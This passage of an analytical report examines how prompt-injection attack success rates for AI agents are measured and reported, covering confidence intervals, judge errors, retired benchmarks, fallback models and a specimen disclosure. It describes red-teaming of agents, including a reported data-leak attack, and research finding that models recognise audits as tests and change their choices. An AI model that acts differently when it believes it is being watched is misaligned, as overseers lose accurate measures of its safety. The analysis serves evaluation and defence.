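| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

A customer who chose the most robust of the three would choose Luna from the first column and Sol from the second.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each test must validly measure what it is meant to measure. The comparison of 97.13% with 2.0% fails the first condition. Rates from the same benchmark can also fail it when the set of attacks changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is 20.0% in Anthropic's July card, which used 1,130 attacks, and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card, which used 1,810.

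### Few scenarios and missing intervals

Anthropic's computer-use test has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. In July, attacks on Opus 5 in the "without thinking" configuration succeeded 0.39% of the time without probes and 0.43% with them. The difference is one success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic correctly describes it as indistinguishable from noise.

The number of scenarios limits the estimate more seriously than the number of attempts does. All 11 successes behind the 0.39% came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded 5.5% of the time. With 1 vulnerable scenario in 14, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios runs from 0.2% to 34%.

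The same row contained another error, which an interval would not have revealed. Gray Swan later found that the runs labeled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. In September, Anthropic published corrected results. The rate for Opus 5 without reasoning was 3.57%, about nine times the original figure, and 4 of the 14 scenarios were broken instead of one. Other changes to the setup may have contributed, but the rate with reasoning fell over the same period, so the correction probably explains most of the increase.

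Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives intervals with its injection rates, though both report uncertainty for other tests. In the September card, Anthropic gives a margin of error for its results on harmful requests in ordinary chats, such as 94.67% ± 0.73%, and OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. Anthropic bolds the best score in each injection table and warns that the bolding doesn't take the margin of error into account.

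These margins are probably wide on the IPI benchmark. The 15-attempt rates of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5 are averages over 37 scenarios. Multiplied by 37, they come to 0.4 and 1.8 scenarios, so a few vulnerable scenarios could account for the entire difference. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 0.02% to 0.16%, and clustering would make it wider.

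The average also leaves out differences between kinds of work. For Fable 5.1, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. For an agent that will operate desktop software, the relevant rate is the 4.1%, which is four times the headline figure.

### Errors by the judge

Every rate also depends on whatever decides which attempts succeeded. If a judge detects a share s of real hijackings and wrongly flags a share f of failed attacks, the measured rate is

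measured = true × s + (1 − true) × f.

Suppose a language model judges whether each attack succeeded, and it detects 90% of hijackings and wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successes. This table shows the attack success rates it would report.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged runs that are real hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 15% |
| 0.02% | 1.02% | 2% |

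The judge works well when attacks often succeed, but for robust agents, most of the successes it reports are failed attacks it misclassified. Attacks actually succeed against one agent in the table a tenth as often as against another, but the measured rates are 1.02% and 1.18%.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful, independently each time, it will report at least one success in 14% of scenarios where all 15 attempts failed, and in 87% of scenarios where all 200 failed. A scenario-level success rate from a long test can therefore consist almost entirely of false alarms.

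The formula can be solved for the true rate:

true = (measured − f) / (s − f).

This helps only if the tester knows f very accurately. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 failed attacks and find no false alarms. When successes are rare, having people read every flagged run takes much less work. In Fable 5.1's IPI test, that would have meant reading five runs.

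Missed hijackings are harder to find. If people read 300 of the runs that the judge marked as failed attacks and find no hijackings, they can conclude only that fewer than 1% of those runs were hijackings. That limit is about 14 times Fable 5.1's measured rate of 0.07%. A better method is to plant known hijackings among the runs. If the judge detects all 60 of 60 planted cases, people can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of similar cases.

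Anthropic's browser test uses a program that checks the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Like AgentDojo's programs, it avoids the risk that an injection misleads the judge, but it can miss harms that its author didn't anticipate. Errors that differ between models also affect comparisons. For example, a judge that overlooks hijackings in long runs will make the model that takes more steps look safer.

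### Benchmarks that developers retire

Developers stop using a benchmark when it is *saturated*, meaning that recent models all score close to the maximum. In July 2026, Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the source of the Opus 4.5 results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. In September, OpenAI dropped two injection tests for the same reason, one on connectors (links to outside services) and one on search and function calling. NeuralTrust, a security company, lists GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from June as 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calling. The second score left room for improvement, but OpenAI doesn't give Astra's score on the retired test, so readers can't tell how far the failures fell.

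The developers' reason is sound if the purpose is to rank models. A tester needs about 47,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between hijacking rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A harder benchmark can distinguish the models with far fewer attempts.

Replacing a test prevents readers from comparing results over time, because an agent with a 2% attack success rate on the new benchmark may be safer than one with a 1% rate on the old benchmark. An old test that can no longer rank models can also still detect when a new version is worse than the last. A developer could keep running it and publish the number of attempts and successes in one line.

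Saturation also applies only to the attacks in the benchmark. An agent can resist all of them and still fail often against new ones, as GPT-5 Mini did in the static and adaptive tests described earlier.

### Which system the rate describes

An attack success rate labeled with one model's name may measure several components, or even another model. In September, Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests on. When one of these classifiers flags a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the published 9.26% success rate mostly measures Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

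Those 369 failed attacks don't show that Fable 5.1 is safe without the classifier. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.8%. They also include only requests that the classifier let through, which may contain milder attacks than the ones it blocked.

The older fallback model answered 57% of requests to Opus 5, which probably explains much of the rise in its attack success rate from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Sonnet 5 never used the fallback, and its rate is 0.3% in both cards, although Anthropic may have reused the earlier result.

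Anthropic says it made the change because outside tests face stricter security requirements as models become more capable, and because users experience the same fallback. An operator needs the rate for the whole system, but comparing how well Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 resist injections requires results for each model alone. Anthropic reports some of the counts separately, which helps with that comparison.

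The July browser test left out a configuration that people use. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without safeguards and with auto mode, which combines probes and a classifier. But its Cowork product always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. Customers who use Cowork without auto mode therefore have the probes without the classifier, a configuration with no published attack success rate.

Summaries can omit these distinctions. The Decoder, for example, described Opus 5 as nearly immune to injections in Anthropic's own software. That description is based on a browser test in which no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Developers' announcements also simplify results. In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing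 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) shortened this to "more resistant than Opus 5".

### Tests that models recognize

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's alignment audits, in which another model puts Claude into simulated situations and looks for misconduct, provide evidence of this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activations and found that, in 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

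These percentages come from audits, and injection tests may be easier or harder to recognize, but they can still give a sense of how large the error could be. Suppose a model recognizes 43% of injection tests and is never hijacked in those, but would be as vulnerable in them as in the rest if it didn't recognize them. Its rate outside the test would then be 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75, times the measured rate. If it recognized 95% of tests, its rate would be 20 times the measured rate. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model carries out a harmful action because it thinks the bank account in the test is fake.

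A tester could estimate how realism affects the hijacking rate by running the same attacks in two versions of each scenario, one with obviously artificial names and data and one with realistic details. When hijackings are rare, this takes many runs. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 12,000 independent runs of each version.

### What developers and outside evaluators disclose

The closest published comparison between the two companies' recent models is on the IPI benchmark, which Gray Swan ran for both.

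| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Attacks in the benchmark | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Safeguards | Misuse classifiers and fallback, nothing specific to injections | A version with safeguards enabled |
| Results by kind of work | Yes | Not in the text |
| The developer's other injection results | Shares of attempts and of scenarios, with and without probes | Average success of the defender per query |
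| Intervals for injection rates | None | None in the text |

The attack sets are almost the same size and the attempt budget is the same, so the difference probably reflects a real advantage for Fable 5.1 on these attacks. The exact size of that advantage is uncertain because the safeguards differ and neither company publishes counts for each scenario.

Anthropic discloses more about injections than OpenAI does. Its tables give both attempt-level and scenario-level rates, so readers can see clustering, and it published the new attacker's success rate of over 90% and Gray Swan's labeling error. The July card lacked a test in which people attacked the newest model directly. Earlier cards had included results from a live bug bounty, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5.

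Google has explained the method of its email test, described earlier, but a comparable result is harder to find. The 15-attempt rate of 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result for a non-Anthropic model in the September comparison, comes from Anthropic's card. Google's email test and the IPI benchmark use different attacks and attacker goals, so results from one can't replace results from the other.

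Outside evaluators supply many of the figures, which readers often see only in the developers' documents. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built the IPI benchmark with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also supplies the automated attacker for Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests. Gray Swan's work makes results more comparable between companies, but a weakness in its collection of attacks can affect several companies' results at once.

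Other outsiders publish a working attack without a success rate. VentureBeat describes how the security company PromptArmor got Claude to leak private data from Cowork, first with a Haiku model and then with Opus 4.5. Like Rehberger's attack on auto mode, PromptArmor's attack shows that a particular hijacking is possible but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

### A specimen report

The following example shows what a developer could publish without revealing the text of any attack. All the data are invented.

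| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Mail agent 3.2, model build of October 14, 2026, input scanner 1.8, default permission rules. No other model answers requests. |
| Test dates | November 2 to 13, 2026 |
| Definition of hijacking | Private data or money reaches a recipient the user did not choose. Blocked actions are counted separately. |
| Attack distribution | 300 scenarios drawn at random from 2,000 combinations of task, place for the injection and attacker goal. Each attempt uses an injection drawn at random from 900 that were not used in training. The agent always reads it. |
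| Counts per scenario, 10 attempts each | 296 scenarios had no hijackings, three had one, and one had four. |
| Observed rates | 7 of 3,000 attempts (0.23%); 4 of 300 scenarios (1.3%) |
| 95% upper bounds | 1.6% of attempts; 3.0% of scenarios within ten attempts |
| Search effort | A named attacker model made up to 500 adaptive attempts in each of 30 other scenarios, with 40 hours of expert help. |
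| Search result | 6 of 30 scenarios broken. The best injection worked in 9 of 20 new runs, so its success rate is at least 26% with 95% confidence. |
| Success check | A program inspects sent messages and payments. It detected all 60 planted hijackings, and people confirmed the seven it flagged. |
| Not measured | How often users' agents encounter injections |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or safeguards change, or if someone reports a new type of working attack |

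Like the 4.1% bound for the auto mode evaluation, the 1.6% bound uses only the first attempt in each scenario, and one of those first attempts succeeded. A reader who believes the repeats were independent can instead use all 3,000 attempts, seven of which succeeded, and get a bound of 0.44%. Readers can calculate both bounds because the report gives the counts.

The scenario with four hijackings accounts for more than half of the successes. If the developer adds that it involved forwarding attachments, a company that has disabled forwarding can see that much of the measured risk doesn't apply to its setup. For a company whose agent must forward attachments, that scenario matters more than the average.

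The search result also matters to an operator whose agent reads mail from strangers. The 0.23% is the success rate for an average recorded injection, but the best injection from the search worked in nearly half of new runs. With 6 of 30 scenarios broken, a 95% upper bound on the share that can be broken is 36%, but this bound applies only to this attacker with this budget.

The expiry date in the specimen is less than three months after the test, and the report could become invalid sooner if the model changes. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and Opus 5.5 sixty days later. On November 9, Anthropic announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A customer whose agent switched from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 that day would have needed new test results, even if the September figures for Fable 5.1 were still accurate.
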